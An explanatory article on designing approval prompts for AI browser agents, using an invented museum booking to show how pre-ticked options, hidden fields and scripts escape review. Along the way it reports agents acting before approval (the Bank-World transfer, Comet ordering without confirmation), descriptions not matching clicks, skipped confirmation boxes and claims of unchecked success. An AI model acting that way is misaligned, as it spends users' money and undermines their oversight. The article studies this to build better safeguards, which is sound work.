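# Showing non-expert users what an AI browser agent is about to do

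## How a browser agent acts on a page and what its user is asked to judge

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating web pages in a browser. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens the site, fills in the fields and presses the buttons for them. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among such products.

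A browser agent's actions have real effects, meaning changes in the world such as money paid, a message sent or personal data disclosed. Some effects are hard or impossible to undo, so many developers make the agent pause before certain steps and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the step. But the agent issues each step as an instruction to the browser, and that instruction may be no more than "click 47".

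A non-expert user here is someone who knows what they want but cannot read page code. They may still know a lot about museums, rail fares or their own bank balance. In *Interaction-Driven Browsing*, a conceptual paper without a user study, Yun and Jang (2025) propose a division of labour that suits such users, in which the user makes the decisions and evaluates the results while the agent handles the page. They also observe that users tend to give broad goals rather than plans, yet still expect the outcome to match what they had in mind. The agent therefore has to settle many details itself, and the user learns how it did so only if something on the screen shows them.

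### An invented example

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Book two museum tickets for 12 December, nothing extra." (The museum, the site and the numbers are all invented.) The agent works its way to a page with a button labelled "Continue" and proposes its next step, "click 47". Element 47 is that button. Pressing it submits a form to citymuseum.example with these fields, in this order:

| Field | Value |
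|---|---|
| date | 2026-12-12 |
| total | 43.00 |
| donation | 5.00 |
| newsletter | 1 |
| qty | 2 |

Two tickets cost £38.00, and the other £5.00 is a donation. The page had already ticked the boxes for the donation and the newsletter, and the agent left them ticked. So the click does most of what the user wanted, but it also makes a donation and signs the user up for the newsletter, both of which the user had ruled out. The user can't see any of this from "click 47".

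### The loop

In a browser agent, a large language model reads the page and chooses what to do. Ordinary code, called the executor, then controls the browser to carry out that choice.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the user's request to the model, which returns one or more structured calls, such as `navigate` with an address and then `read_page`. The executor runs the calls in order and returns a result for each, which may be a line of acknowledgement, the text of the page, or a picture of it. The model uses the results to issue its next calls, and the cycle repeats until it replies in plain text. Google's *Computer use* describes a similar loop with two additions. The model's reply includes a stated intent, its reason for choosing the action, and may include a safety decision that classes the action as allowed,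 needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. The application performs the action only once it is allowed or the user has confirmed it.

The approval prompt should appear after the model chooses an action and before the executor clicks. The page has not changed yet, so the user can stop the step without having to undo anything.

Some agents take one action per step, like the one in *Back to Basics* (2026), but others return several actions in a single turn. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each call in the batch, because a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn. Developers still have a strong reason to use batches. On a form with 28 fields, Vardanyan's agent needed 10 calls and 104.5 seconds when it grouped its actions, compared with 38 calls and 245.1 seconds when it took them one at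 a time.

The model's own account of its progress is also unreliable. Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, sometimes acts as if a step succeeded without explicitly checking the result.

### How the page reaches the model

A person looks at a page. A model receives some encoding of it, and the encoding decides what the agent's next action can refer to. The museum's button might reach a model in any of these forms:

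| What the model receives | The button in it | The action |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | `<button type="submit" class="btn">Continue</button>`, amid the rest of the markup | click that node |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Continue" [ref=47]` | click ref 47 |
| Numbered list, or numbered screenshot | `[47] <button Continue/>`, or a "47" drawn over the button | click 47 |
| Screenshot alone | the picture of the button | click x=612, y=840 |

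The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's internal tree of everything on a page, which programs can read and change. It is unwieldy because it is so complete. Vardanyan shows a form with a single text box, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of markup, made up of nested containers, styling hooks and decoration.

The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page, built for screen readers (software that reads pages aloud to blind users). It lists each control with its role (the kind of control, such as button or text box) and its label (the text that identifies it to people or assistive software, such as "Continue"). *Plan-MCTS* (2026) describes the tree as keeping buttons, links and input fields, with their names and states, and leaving out decorative tags and scripts. In the tree, Vardanyan's weight field shrinks to two lines. Playwright, Microsoft's software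 for automating browsers, gives models a similar snapshot. A text box appears in it as `textbox "What needs to be done?" [ref=e5]`, and the model types into the box by citing `e5`.

The tree has gaps. Vardanyan reports that even well-known form builders ship buttons with no label, and that applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw their interface as a picture, so the tree has no separate controls to list. Earlier pages may also be missing from the model's input. In the text-based set-up of *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent gets the user's instruction, its last action, any error, the page's address and a tree filtered to the visible, clickable controls. When the conversation would exceed 26,000 tokens (word fragments), the software replaces the oldest turns with a short summary. An agent with a similar limit could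 reach the museum's last page with the ticket price only in the summary, or missing altogether.

Many systems flatten the page further, into a numbered list of controls. *SCUBA* (2025), a test of agents on Salesforce's business software, gives an example list that begins with entries such as `[4] <button Favorites list/>`. Three of the first 21 entries are named only "Expand". The same numbers can also be marked on a screenshot, which works well unless the page is crowded. Vardanyan found that in a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide, the marks overlap so much that the screenshot is unreadable.

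The executor assigns these numbers and keeps the table that links each one to an element of the page. So 47 means nothing outside that table, and it may refer to a different element a moment later. Vardanyan describes a case where 10 is a "Cancel" button in one reading of the page and a "Delete" button in the next. His remedy is to attach a version to every number and refuse any action that cites an old version. Anthropic treats a reference as valid only until the tab moves to another page or the DOM changes materially, and tells developers not to renumber references they have already assigned. This matters for approval because a user may take half a minute to answer a prompt, and the page can change in that time.

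When an agent works from a screenshot alone, its action doesn't name what it will click. One example in OpenAI's developer guide is a left click at x=405, y=157. A program can still find out what is at that point by querying the page, as sample code in the same guide does. Before allowing a click, the code looks up the position of the one control it permits and checks whether the point falls inside it. It checks again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the click was approved.

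The choice of encoding can greatly affect an agent's success, but the effect depends on the model. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 2,910 short tasks, such as filtering a table and pressing "Apply", while varying what the models saw and how they named their targets. A checking program passed a task only if the page ended in the right state. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, but only 48.9% with the screenshot alone. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, passing 83.8% of the tasks compared with 81.5% with it.

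One model and a gap of two points are weak evidence. But if strong models go on to do as well from pixels, developers will have less reason to supply the tree for the agent, and the better reason to read it will be that it helps the user. An explanation has to start from the tree's labels and roles, and safety rules can use them too. Vardanyan points out that an executor can block a click on any control whose label includes "refund" or "delete" until someone confirms it, and that clicks by coordinate allow few such guarantees.

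### The raw actions

A raw action is an instruction that the agent sends to the browser. The list of possible actions is short and much the same across agents. *Available Tools*, the documentation for the widely used open-source library Browser Use, lists actions such as navigating to an address, clicking an element by its number, entering text, sending keystrokes, scrolling and uploading a file. Anthropic's toolset has 31 actions, many of which are kinds of click or ways of reading the page.

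None of the 31 actions in this toolset is called "submit", so an agent submits a form by clicking a button or pressing a key. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model clicks a search box, types a word and presses Enter, and the browser loads a page of results. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual test of web agents, a single `fill` action both enters values into a form and submits it. With an agent built that way, the user can't review the completed form before it is sent. Designers therefore determine where a prompt can appear when they choose the list of actions, perhaps without thinking about prompts.

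Typing into a form can have an effect even before the agent submits it. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it. The rule makes sense because a page's code can read a field as soon as it contains text.

Scripts are the hardest case for a user to judge. A script is a short program that the model writes and the executor runs, and it can do the work of many clicks. Anthropic leaves its script action off unless the developer enables it, because the code runs with the page's full privileges, including access to its cookies and stored data. OpenAI, by contrast, recommends scripts as the normal method for its GPT-6 Astra model, noting that one call can combine actions, loops and conditional logic. OpenAI also wants the scripts to run in an isolated environment that applies the developer's permission rules, so the two positions are not completely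 opposed. But using scripts as the normal method complicates approval, because when the pending step is a program with a loop, it is no longer obvious what to show the user as "the next action".

Some systems do attach a description to the action. Glama's *browser_click*, a listing of the click command in Microsoft's Playwright server, shows one field for the exact element and a separate, optional field for a human-readable description, "used to obtain permission". The first field determines where the click lands. The model writes the description, and nothing in the two fields' definitions requires the description to match the element. An agent could ask permission to "continue to the next page" but click the button that submits the museum's form, and the browser would accept the command.

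### What the user has to judge

A user who sees a prompt for "click 47" must judge what will happen, whether it is what they asked for, and whether it can be undone. The answers come from different places, so a prompt can help with one question but not another.

The page and the form it is about to send show most of what will happen. The museum click sends five values to citymuseum.example, and ordinary code in the browser can read them. That code cannot determine what the museum's server will do with them, such as whether it will complete the sale or show another page first. The label "Continue" could describe either outcome, and labels can mislead in other ways too.

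Judging whether the action is what the user asked for means comparing its effect with the request. The date and the number of tickets match, but the donation and the newsletter do not, because the user asked for "nothing extra". A user who sees only a total of £43.00 may well approve it, since that is a plausible price for two museum tickets. Showing the £38.00 for tickets and the £5.00 donation separately reveals the mismatch. A program could make only part of this comparison, because a nine-word request leaves things out and only the user knows what they would have added.

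Whether the submission can be undone depends on the museum's terms, which appear in neither the form nor the request. The answer may also differ by field. The user can probably leave a mailing list easily, but the tickets or the donation may be non-refundable. The user need not refuse a submission just because it can't be undone. If the form held two non-refundable tickets for the right day and nothing else, the user should approve it.

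OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of the company's guide, says a confirmation should explain the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. The user then learns what will happen and some of what could go wrong, but has to compare the action with their request from memory.

A prompt that offers only "allow" and "refuse" gives the user no good choice in the museum case. Allowing the click adds a donation and a newsletter that the user had excluded, and refusing it stops the booking. The user would want the agent to untick two boxes before pressing the button, but they can ask for that only if they know the boxes are there.

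## Why the effect of a click is hard to state on an arbitrary website

An approval prompt could warn the user about the museum donation if the agent had a list of what every control on every website does when pressed. HTML, the language of web pages, seems like the start of such a list because it has separate tags for links, buttons and forms, and browsers treat each tag in a fixed way.

INTACT, the system Iqbal presents in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), confines each step of a browser agent to what the chosen element can do. It works this out by applying 76 rules to the element's tag and attributes, then 14 more that adjust the result for the element's surroundings. A disabled button, for example, loses all its interactions. The rules can assign thirteen kinds of effect, such as moving to another page or sending a request, all of which a program can observe in the browser. Iqbal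 leaves it to another layer of software to judge whether a request amounts to a purchase.

He also sorts the effects by whether anyone can undo them. A change to the page itself is local and reversible. Sending a request is external, because nobody can recall it. Submitting a form and moving to another page are "undetermined", because the rules can't determine what happens next. INTACT planned 1,091 ordinary tasks on the home pages of real sites. Excluding steps that only read text, roughly a third of the steps were undetermined and about three in five were external. Users learn little even from the label "external", since following a link to a museum's opening hours also sends a request.

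A rulebook can establish that clicking "Continue" submits a form, but not that submitting the form makes a donation. The reasons vary from page to page, and several can apply to the same button.

### Missing, vague and shared labels

Many controls have no label. The accessibility group WebAIM (2025) ran an automatic checker on the home pages of a million leading websites and found that 29.6% of the pages had buttons with no text and 34.2% of all form inputs lacked a proper label. The 2026 figures in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* are slightly worse, with empty buttons on 30.6% of pages. Both surveys cover only home pages, so checkout pages may be better or worse. But shopping sites had the most errors of any category in WebAIM's 2025 survey, at 71 per page compared with an average of 51.

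An agent may recognise an unlabelled icon and still not know what clicking it will do. Clicking a heart beside a pair of shoes may add them to a private wish list, while clicking the same heart beside a stranger's photograph may publish a "like" under the user's name and notify the stranger.

Vague labels are a separate problem, because the control has a name but the name doesn't help. WebAIM found links with text such as "more", "click here" or "continue" on 13.7% of home pages. A checker that flags these words from a list will still miss a label that is specific but wrong. One of Iqbal's records describes a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had inserted into a site's own page. The button was inside an advertising link, so the rules recorded that a click would open the advertiser's page. A user who approved "Buy Now" would not have made a purchase.

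Even buttons with the same clear label can do different things on different sites. "Book now" may charge a card on one hotel's site and hold a room without payment on another's. "Cancel" usually just closes a box, but on a subscription page it may end the subscription.

The way a control responds can vary too. *StressWeb* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with irregular websites, includes pages on which some buttons need a double click. In one version, the page gives no notice of the change, and a single click only selects the item. Two pages can therefore look identical but respond differently to the same action. These pages were made for the test, so they don't show how often real sites behave this way.

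A developer could write a separate dictionary for each popular site, but each one would need constant updating. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why the page an agent sees can change, including translation, pop-ups, layouts that adapt to the screen, and A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions to different visitors at the same time. During an A/B test, a dictionary entry could be right for one user and wrong for another.

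### What the server already knows

Some of the information that determines a click's effect is stored on the server, not on the page. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) describes HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to communicate with websites, as "stateless", meaning that it treats each request independently. To link requests, sites give the browser a cookie, a short code that it returns with every later request. The server uses the code to look up who the visitor is and what they have done so far.

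Suppose a user has chosen a sofa, a fabric and a delivery date, and the last page has a "Place order" button. The form behind it may contain a single field, `order=8812`, while the shop's database stores the sofa, the price and the date under that number. A program could not determine from the form alone what the user was buying.

Being signed in also changes what a click does. "Buy again" may lead a signed-out visitor to a sign-in page but complete a purchase for a signed-in customer with a saved card and address. Iqbal describes a test on a counterfeit Walmart site, where researchers told Perplexity's Comet browser to order an Apple Watch. Comet sometimes placed the order within seconds, using the stored card and address, and never asked the user to confirm it.

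### Options that nobody chose

The museum's pre-ticked boxes show that an effect may not match any action the agent took. The agent never clicked "donate", so a complete list of its clicks would contain no donation. To find the donation, a program has to check the state of the form, including the fields the agent didn't change.

Some of those parts are hidden inputs, fields that the browser submits with the form but never displays, so the user has no box to untick. For example, a free-trial page might show fields for a name and a card number while a hidden field holds `renewal=annual`. Iqbal notes that hidden inputs are missing from the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads only the tree would not find this field either.

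Some preset options are harmless. A hidden field may only carry the language of the page, and a pre-ticked "email my receipt" box is usually what the user wants. An explanation that listed every default would therefore make an important one, such as an annual renewal, harder to notice.

### Code that runs after the click

Scripts make the page's description of a control less reliable. A developer can give a button code that runs only when someone presses it, and that code can collect new information before it sends anything. For example, the "Continue" button on a theatre site might run a script that checks whether the chosen seats are still free. If they are taken, the script submits the nearest free pair instead, which may cost more or less. Before the click, the page contains neither the final seats nor the final price, so no program could read them from it.

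Developers can also define their own elements, whose behaviour depends entirely on a script. INTACT's rules cannot classify such an element from its tag, so INTACT will not act on it unless its markup declares a role such as "button". This is safe but would leave an agent stuck on some pages.

The code that runs when a user clicks may not come from the site's own developers. Iqbal crawled 1,270 home pages in September 2026, and on 836 of them scripts from outside domains had changed the text, attributes or attached code of the site's own elements. Some of those domains belong to the site under another name, so the figure overstates how much outsiders interfere. Still, a site's developers may not know exactly what one of their buttons does on a given day.

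### Forms that save as the user types

Some pages act on input before anyone presses "Submit", although many prompts are designed on the assumption that nothing happens until then. A settings page may apply each change as soon as a switch is flipped, and a shared document may show colleagues each letter as it is typed. If an agent enters the wrong dates in a leave-request form that saves each field as it is filled in, the employer's system stores them before any prompt about submitting the form appears.

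Iqbal's rules partly account for this. They classify typing into a lone text box on the site's own page as a local change. Typing inside a form is undetermined, because it can submit the form. Typing in a frame that belongs to another company, such as a payment provider's card fields, is external, because that company can read the text immediately. But the rules apply to kinds of field, so they cannot identify the particular leave form that saves as it is filled in.

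### One act, many actions

People describe tasks in larger units than a browser agent's actions. "Move my appointment to 12 March" may require the agent to open a calendar, press "next month" three times, click on the 12, choose a time and press "Save". *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes such tasks as long sequences of actions in which the agent must keep track of many intermediate states of the page. Even a single page component may take several steps to operate, and *CI4A* (2026) proposes that components offer agents one command to replace those steps.

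In the appointment example, only "Save" has an effect outside the page, but the earlier clicks determine almost everything the user cares about. If the agent pressed "next month" four times, the final step would still be described as "click Save". Prompting before each of the seven clicks would make the user approve six that mean nothing alone, while prompting only at the end requires recovering the date and time from the state of the page.

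### What GET and POST were meant to tell the browser

The web has a convention for separating reading from acting. Each HTTP request carries a method, usually GET or POST. According to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a GET request should only retrieve data, while a POST request submits something and often changes data on the server. GET is called a "safe" method because it is not meant to change anything on the server.

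The convention's authors had users in mind. An early text of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, explains that browsers can present POST in a special way so that people know a possibly unsafe action is coming. A later edition, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, advises browsers to distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones when they offer actions to a user. If every site followed the convention, an agent could let GET requests through and stop at each POST. These four requests, three of them invented, show what goes wrong:

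| Request | What the method suggests | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /exhibitions?month=12` | reads | lists December's exhibitions |
| `GET /notes?delete=31` | reads | deletes note 31 |
| `POST /feed`, with a search term | may change something | returns search results |
| `POST /orders` | may change something | places an order |

The kind of fault in the second row became notorious in May 2005. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. The software company 37signals found that the program was also following links such as "delete this" in Backpack, its online organiser. Gruber (2005) quotes Jason Fried of 37signals complaining that the program ignored the "Are you sure?" boxes. The trade magazine eWeek reported that a few users of 37signals' products had complained of deleted accounts.

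Developers had reasons for putting actions behind links. Ian Bicking, a programmer, explained at the time that HTML doesn't allow one form inside another, which makes it hard to put a submit button wherever a designer wants one, and that buttons were hard to restyle. He thought it unrealistic to expect the owners of old, neglected applications to fix them. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that the standard also allowed exceptions, because it said that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions, and in such documents that phrase is not an absolute ban.

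These reports show how an agent could accidentally bypass a site's safeguards. An "Are you sure?" box of this kind is code that runs when someone clicks the link. Web Accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the code never ran. An agent that navigates to the address instead of clicking the link would also skip the box. The reports are more than twenty years old, and they don't show how many sites still delete things in response to a GET request.

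Developers also routinely commit the opposite breach, using POST for requests that only read data. Many send searches by POST because a search can be too long for an address, and because addresses tend to end up in logs and bookmarks. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, give the example in the table's third row. They note that nobody can readily tell that the request is a harmless query without specific knowledge of the server. An agent that stopped at every POST would therefore ask its user to approve searches.

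RFC 10008, an internet standard since June 2026, adds an HTTP method called QUERY. A QUERY request can carry a long search in its body, as a POST does, but the method marks it as a request that changes nothing. QUERY is the first new standard method since 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). It should eventually reduce the number of harmless POSTs, though old sites may never adopt it. Programming libraries and content-delivery networks also still have to add support, according to *The HTTP QUERY Method Implemented in Python*.

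Even on a site that follows the convention, a "safe" request can disclose private information, because "safe" refers only to changes on the server. A search for an illness sent by GET puts the name of the illness in the address, which systems along the way may record. Reschke and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to prefer QUERY for sensitive searches.

### When the agent runs a script

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts on one control at a time, but a script can act on many. Suppose a user asks to leave all the shop newsletters on an account page, and the agent proposes this invented script:

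```
for (const row of document.querySelectorAll(".subscription"))
  if (row.textContent.toLowerCase().includes("shop"))
    row.querySelector("button").click();
```

The script presses the first button in each row of the subscription list that contains "shop". The number of presses depends on what is in the list when the script runs. "Workshop safety alerts" also contains "shop", so the user would lose those too. If the first button in some rows is "Edit", the script will open forms instead of ending subscriptions. A prompt that read "Unsubscribe from shop newsletters" would accurately describe the agent's purpose but not what the script would do.

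A script can also send a request without using any control on the page. The line `fetch("/unsubscribe-all", {method: "POST"})` could end every subscription on a site that accepts such a request. There would be no label to quote or button to highlight, and any confirmation box attached to the page's own button would not appear. Rules like Iqbal's offer little help because they assign effects to page elements, and this request doesn't involve one. INTACT's planner avoids this problem by restricting the agent to clicking, typing and selecting.

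How common such scripts are in 2026 is only partly clear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides, as described earlier, differ on whether agents should normally use them. Writing in October 2026, Iqbal still describes Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome as products that read pages, click, fill in forms and navigate. These sources don't show how many steps consumer agents take by script. But since OpenAI recommends scripts, designers of approval prompts should expect to encounter them.

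### Is a visible click more transparent than an API call?

Some agents use an API (application programming interface) instead of operating web pages. An API is a set of named functions that a service offers to other programs. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on the task of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An API agent can do it in one call, while an agent that uses the graphical interface opens the calendar, finds the day, fills in the fields and presses a button.

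Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent using the graphical interface is more transparent than one calling APIs. The user can watch each click and keystroke and can step in, whereas API calls often run in the background and leave only a result. They argue this from how the agents work, without measuring what users understand. Their point about stepping in is convincing for a slow task with many reversible steps. A user who sees the agent open the wrong week can stop it before it saves anything.

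The argument is weaker for the effects of a click. Someone who watches an agent press "Continue" on the museum's page sees the click but learns nothing about the newsletter. Some actions also don't appear on the screen. Iqbal built a mock checkout page where a dishonest payment provider had placed an extra field outside the visible area, with a request for the names of the items in the basket. An agent that planned from the whole page included a step to type the names into that field. A user watching the screen would have seen the agent enter only the card details.

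An API call can be easier to explain than a click if the product shows it. The calendar request might be `create_event(title="LLM Agent", date="8 March", start="16:00", minutes=60)`, which includes the action and its details. The list of functions is also finite, so a developer can write a plain description of each one in advance. Arbitrary websites have no such set of descriptions. The descriptions can still be incomplete. For example, a function called `update_booking` might charge a fee that isn't clear from its name. If the product doesn't show the call, the user is worse off than with clicks, because they may not know it happened.

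Products can also combine named functions with operation of the visible interface. Zhang and colleagues describe wrappers that offer a named function, such as one that generates a report between two dates, and carry it out by operating the old interface underneath. A user could then approve the function by name and watch the steps. A browser agent that runs scripts can instead leave the page in view while a program sends requests that do not appear on the screen and have no name the user would recognise.

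## Reading the effect from the pending request

An approval prompt can take its facts from the button's label, from the agent's own account of the step, or from the request that the browser is about to send. For the museum booking, a user would get very different information from each:

| Source | Who or what produces it | What the user would read |
|---|---|---|
| Button's label | the museum's developers | "Continue" |
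| Agent's account | the language model | perhaps "Complete the booking for two tickets" |
| Pending request | the browser, from the state of the form | five values for citymuseum.example, including a donation and a newsletter sign-up |

The label is easy to obtain and matches what the user can see on the page, but the museum's developers wrote it for people who could also see the boxes above it. The agent's account is the easiest to read, and it can mention the purpose of the step, which isn't in the form. But a model that overlooked the ticked boxes while filling in the form will probably overlook them again when describing it. The request is the hardest to read but the only one of the three that the museum's server will act on.

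There is some evidence that people judge actions better when they see the exact values. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed in email, shared documents and purchasing. One group of 20 saw a short description of each action. Another 20 also saw its arguments, the exact values the agent would pass to the tool. The first group approved 55.0% of the actions they should have refused, and the second approved 43.3%. Both groups approved about nine in ten of the harmless actions. The median decision took 23.4 seconds with the arguments and 16.3 seconds without them.

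The groups were small, and the study used its statistical models to compare two other interfaces, so chance may explain some of the 12-point difference. Accurate facts seem to help, but the people who saw the exact values still approved more than two in five of the actions they should have refused.

### What the user approves must be what runs

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts a rule from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires software to show the user the same document that it signs. Makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, follow this rule by showing each payment on the device's own screen, because the software on the owner's computer could display a different payment.

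For agents, Weng sets four conditions:

1. Trusted software derives the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going.
3. The user reads and answers it somewhere the agent can neither draw nor click.
4. Nothing runs under the approval except the action that the user approved.

Weng accepts that no software can fully meet the second condition, because no program can interpret every action. The fallback is to label whatever the software can't interpret as uninspectable, and never to present it as safe. Weng's prototype checks the commands that coding agents run on a computer. Given 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a prompt. But it marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable, mostly because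 the program was not on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the description, and Weng did not test whether people understand the description.

Banks already follow a similar rule. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe the European standard for online payments, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee on display. Agent software is often less strict. They audited ten agent frameworks and found that, in four of the eight where they could measure it, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

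An agent can break the rule without any bad intent. In *Bank-World* (2026), an agent in a simulated bank obtained a manager's approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence that the right figure was $51,800. It requested approval for the larger sum but made the transfer while that request was still pending. The manager approved the request three minutes later, but the agent got no credit because the approval had to come first. To prevent this mistake, the software that sends the money has to compare the sum with the one the manager approved, because asking for approval does not block the transfer.

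### How the Verifiable Action Card builds its record

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to browser agents. Before the agent takes a step that may be irreversible, ordinary code in the executor builds an action record, a structured statement of what the step will do. The code doesn't use the language model to build the record, so this adds almost no delay or cost.

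The routine starts from the element that the agent is about to click and finds the form around it. It takes the destination from the address the form submits to. If there is no such address, it uses the link's address, and failing that, the page's own. It copies the element's label. Then it goes through the form's fields in order, skips the empty ones, and fills three slots:

| Slot | Where the routine finds a value |
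|---|---|
| Recipient | a field named `to`, `email`, `iban`, `address` or `payee`, or any field that contains an email address |
| Amount | a field named `amount`, `price`, `total` or `qty` |
| File | a file-upload field |

Each slot holds one value, so a later match replaces an earlier one. A field that fits none of the slots is left out of the record.

A second routine determines whether the step is a committing action, meaning one with an effect outside the page that is hard or impossible to undo. It ignores the label, which the website controls, and looks for structural signs. Any one of these is enough:

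- The agent clicks a submit button.
- The agent clicks any button inside a form that sends its data by POST, or types into such a form and submits it.
- The agent presses Ctrl+Enter or its Mac equivalent, which many message editors treat as "send".

These signs are quick to check but only roughly accurate. A button that only opens a calendar counts as committing if it sits inside a POST form. A site's search button counts too, although the same search can pass unnoticed if the agent types the words and submits them in one action. Some real commitments show none of the signs. For example, a "Place order" control built from a custom element and a script, outside any form, would not trigger a prompt.

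For each committing action, a third routine compares the record with the user's request. It rates the risk as elevated if the recipient is an outside party whose address or domain the user didn't mention, if the user didn't mention the amount, or if nothing in the request suggests that the user wanted to commit to anything. The last rule is meant to catch steps the user never asked for, such as submitting a form when they only wanted a summary of reviews. If none of the three applies, the user gets a lighter prompt that takes a single tap.

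The rules also produce warnings about ordinary steps. Suppose the user asks when the museum opens on 26 December, and the agent clicks the search button on the museum's site. The click counts as committing, but the question doesn't ask the agent to commit to anything, so the search is rated as an elevated risk. A request to "email Sarah about Friday" gets the same rating because it doesn't include Sarah's address. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is heuristic and can cause needless warnings.

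### Running the routine on the museum form

When the agent proposes to click "Continue", the routine goes through the museum's five fields in order. The date fits no slot. The total fits the amount slot, so the routine stores 43.00 there. The donation and the newsletter fit no slot. Finally `qty` also fits the amount slot, and its value replaces the total. The finished record is:

| Part of the record | Value |
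|---|---|
| Committing action | yes |
| Destination | citymuseum.example |
| Recipient | none |
| Amount | 2 |
| File | none |
| Label | Continue |

A user would learn that something with an amount of 2 was going to the museum, but not about the £43.00, the donation or the newsletter. If the museum's developers had put the quantity before the total, the amount would have been 43.00 for the same purchase.

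This run assumes that a field's whole name must match. The published pseudocode doesn't define the matching. If part of a name is enough, the result is worse, because "Total" begins with "to" and the routine would record 43.00 as the recipient.

The risk check then looks for the amount, 2, in "Book two museum tickets for 12 December, nothing extra", so its rating doesn't depend on the price. If it compares whole numbers, it won't find 2, because the user wrote "two", and it will rate the booking as an elevated risk. If it searches for the character "2", it will find it in "12" and rate the booking as ordinary.

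Correcting the overwritten amount would not be enough. The user didn't specify a price, so a warning would appear at £43.00 and also at £38.00, the total if the agent had unticked both boxes. People often don't specify a price. If the warning appears on most of their purchases, it won't help them recognise the one that includes a donation.

Kodathala and colleagues require that different effects always produce different cards, and the museum form fails this test. The amount is 2 and the rest of the record is the same whether or not the boxes are ticked, so the user couldn't tell the two bookings apart by reading the card.

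### What a better record needs

A better routine would start with everything the form is about to send. Code can get this list directly from the browser. The list includes hidden fields and leaves out unticked boxes. The routine should keep every value and store quantities and prices in separate slots. If two fields fit the same slot, it should record both.

It should also record who set each value. The executor already has this information, because it carried out every action the agent took. For the museum form, the result might look like this:

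| Value | Probable meaning | Set by | In the user's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date=2026-12-12` | day of the visit | agent | yes |
| `qty=2` | number of tickets | agent | yes |
| `total=43.00` | price to pay | page | no price given |
| `donation=5.00` | donation | page | no |
| `newsletter=1` | newsletter sign-up | page | no |

The last two rows stand out because the page set them and the user never asked for them. The table also separates the price, which the user left open, from the donation, which conflicts with "nothing extra". Code can find the open details by matching text, but recognising the conflict requires understanding the request. Either the user has to do that, or a model has to do it and draft a warning for them.

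For an open price, code can still check the total against the price listed earlier. If the ticket page listed tickets at £19.00 each, two should cost £38.00, and the routine can report that the total is £5.00 higher. The routine has to store the listed price, which may no longer be in the model's input by then.

The form gives the total as "43.00" without a currency and doesn't show whether that includes the donation. The routine has to take both facts from the text of the page. Since the museum wrote that text, the record should mark these facts as the site's claims and keep them separate from the values in the request.

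The record should also note when the routine can't interpret a field. On a German site, the price might be in a field named `betrag`. The published routine would leave the amount slot empty, and because its risk check only examines amounts it has found, the missing price would cause no warning and the purchase would look safer. Under Weng's rule, the price would appear as something the browser could not read.

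A complete record would be too long to show on many sites, since a form can contain dozens of hidden fields. Choosing which values to show and how to word them is a separate task, but a designer can only choose from the facts that the routine has kept.

### Drawing the card and checking the request as it leaves

Irshad and colleagues' browser draws the card in its own frame, outside the web page, so the page's code can't restyle the card, cover it or add text to it. The browser also shows every value as plain text, so code hidden in a field can't change how the card looks. "Deny" is the card's most prominent button, and the card shows whether details such as the recipient came from the user's request or from the page.

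The page can still change after the user approves. The theatre button described earlier, which swaps sold-out seats for another pair when pressed, would send a price that was not on the page when the browser built the record. To catch this, the browser stores the approved recipient and amount and compares them with those in the outgoing request, ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters and number format. If the values still differ, the browser cancels the action and shows the card again, so the theatre customer would see the new price before paying.

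The comparison can only catch changes to values the browser recorded. For the museum form, the browser would have stored an amount of 2. If the total rose from £43.00 to £53.00 after the user approved it, the amount would still be 2 and the request would go out. The check could also miss a doubled donation. The paper describes the check inconsistently, limiting it to the recipient and amount in one passage and adding the verb and destination in another.

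Weng's prototype is stricter. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the action changes, and blocks any action whose hash differs from the approved one. That works for a fixed command, but many websites add a one-time security code to each form and may refresh it while the user is reading. A strict comparison would then reject requests even when nothing the user cares about had changed. A browser probably needs to compare every value that means something to the user and allow the security codes to change.

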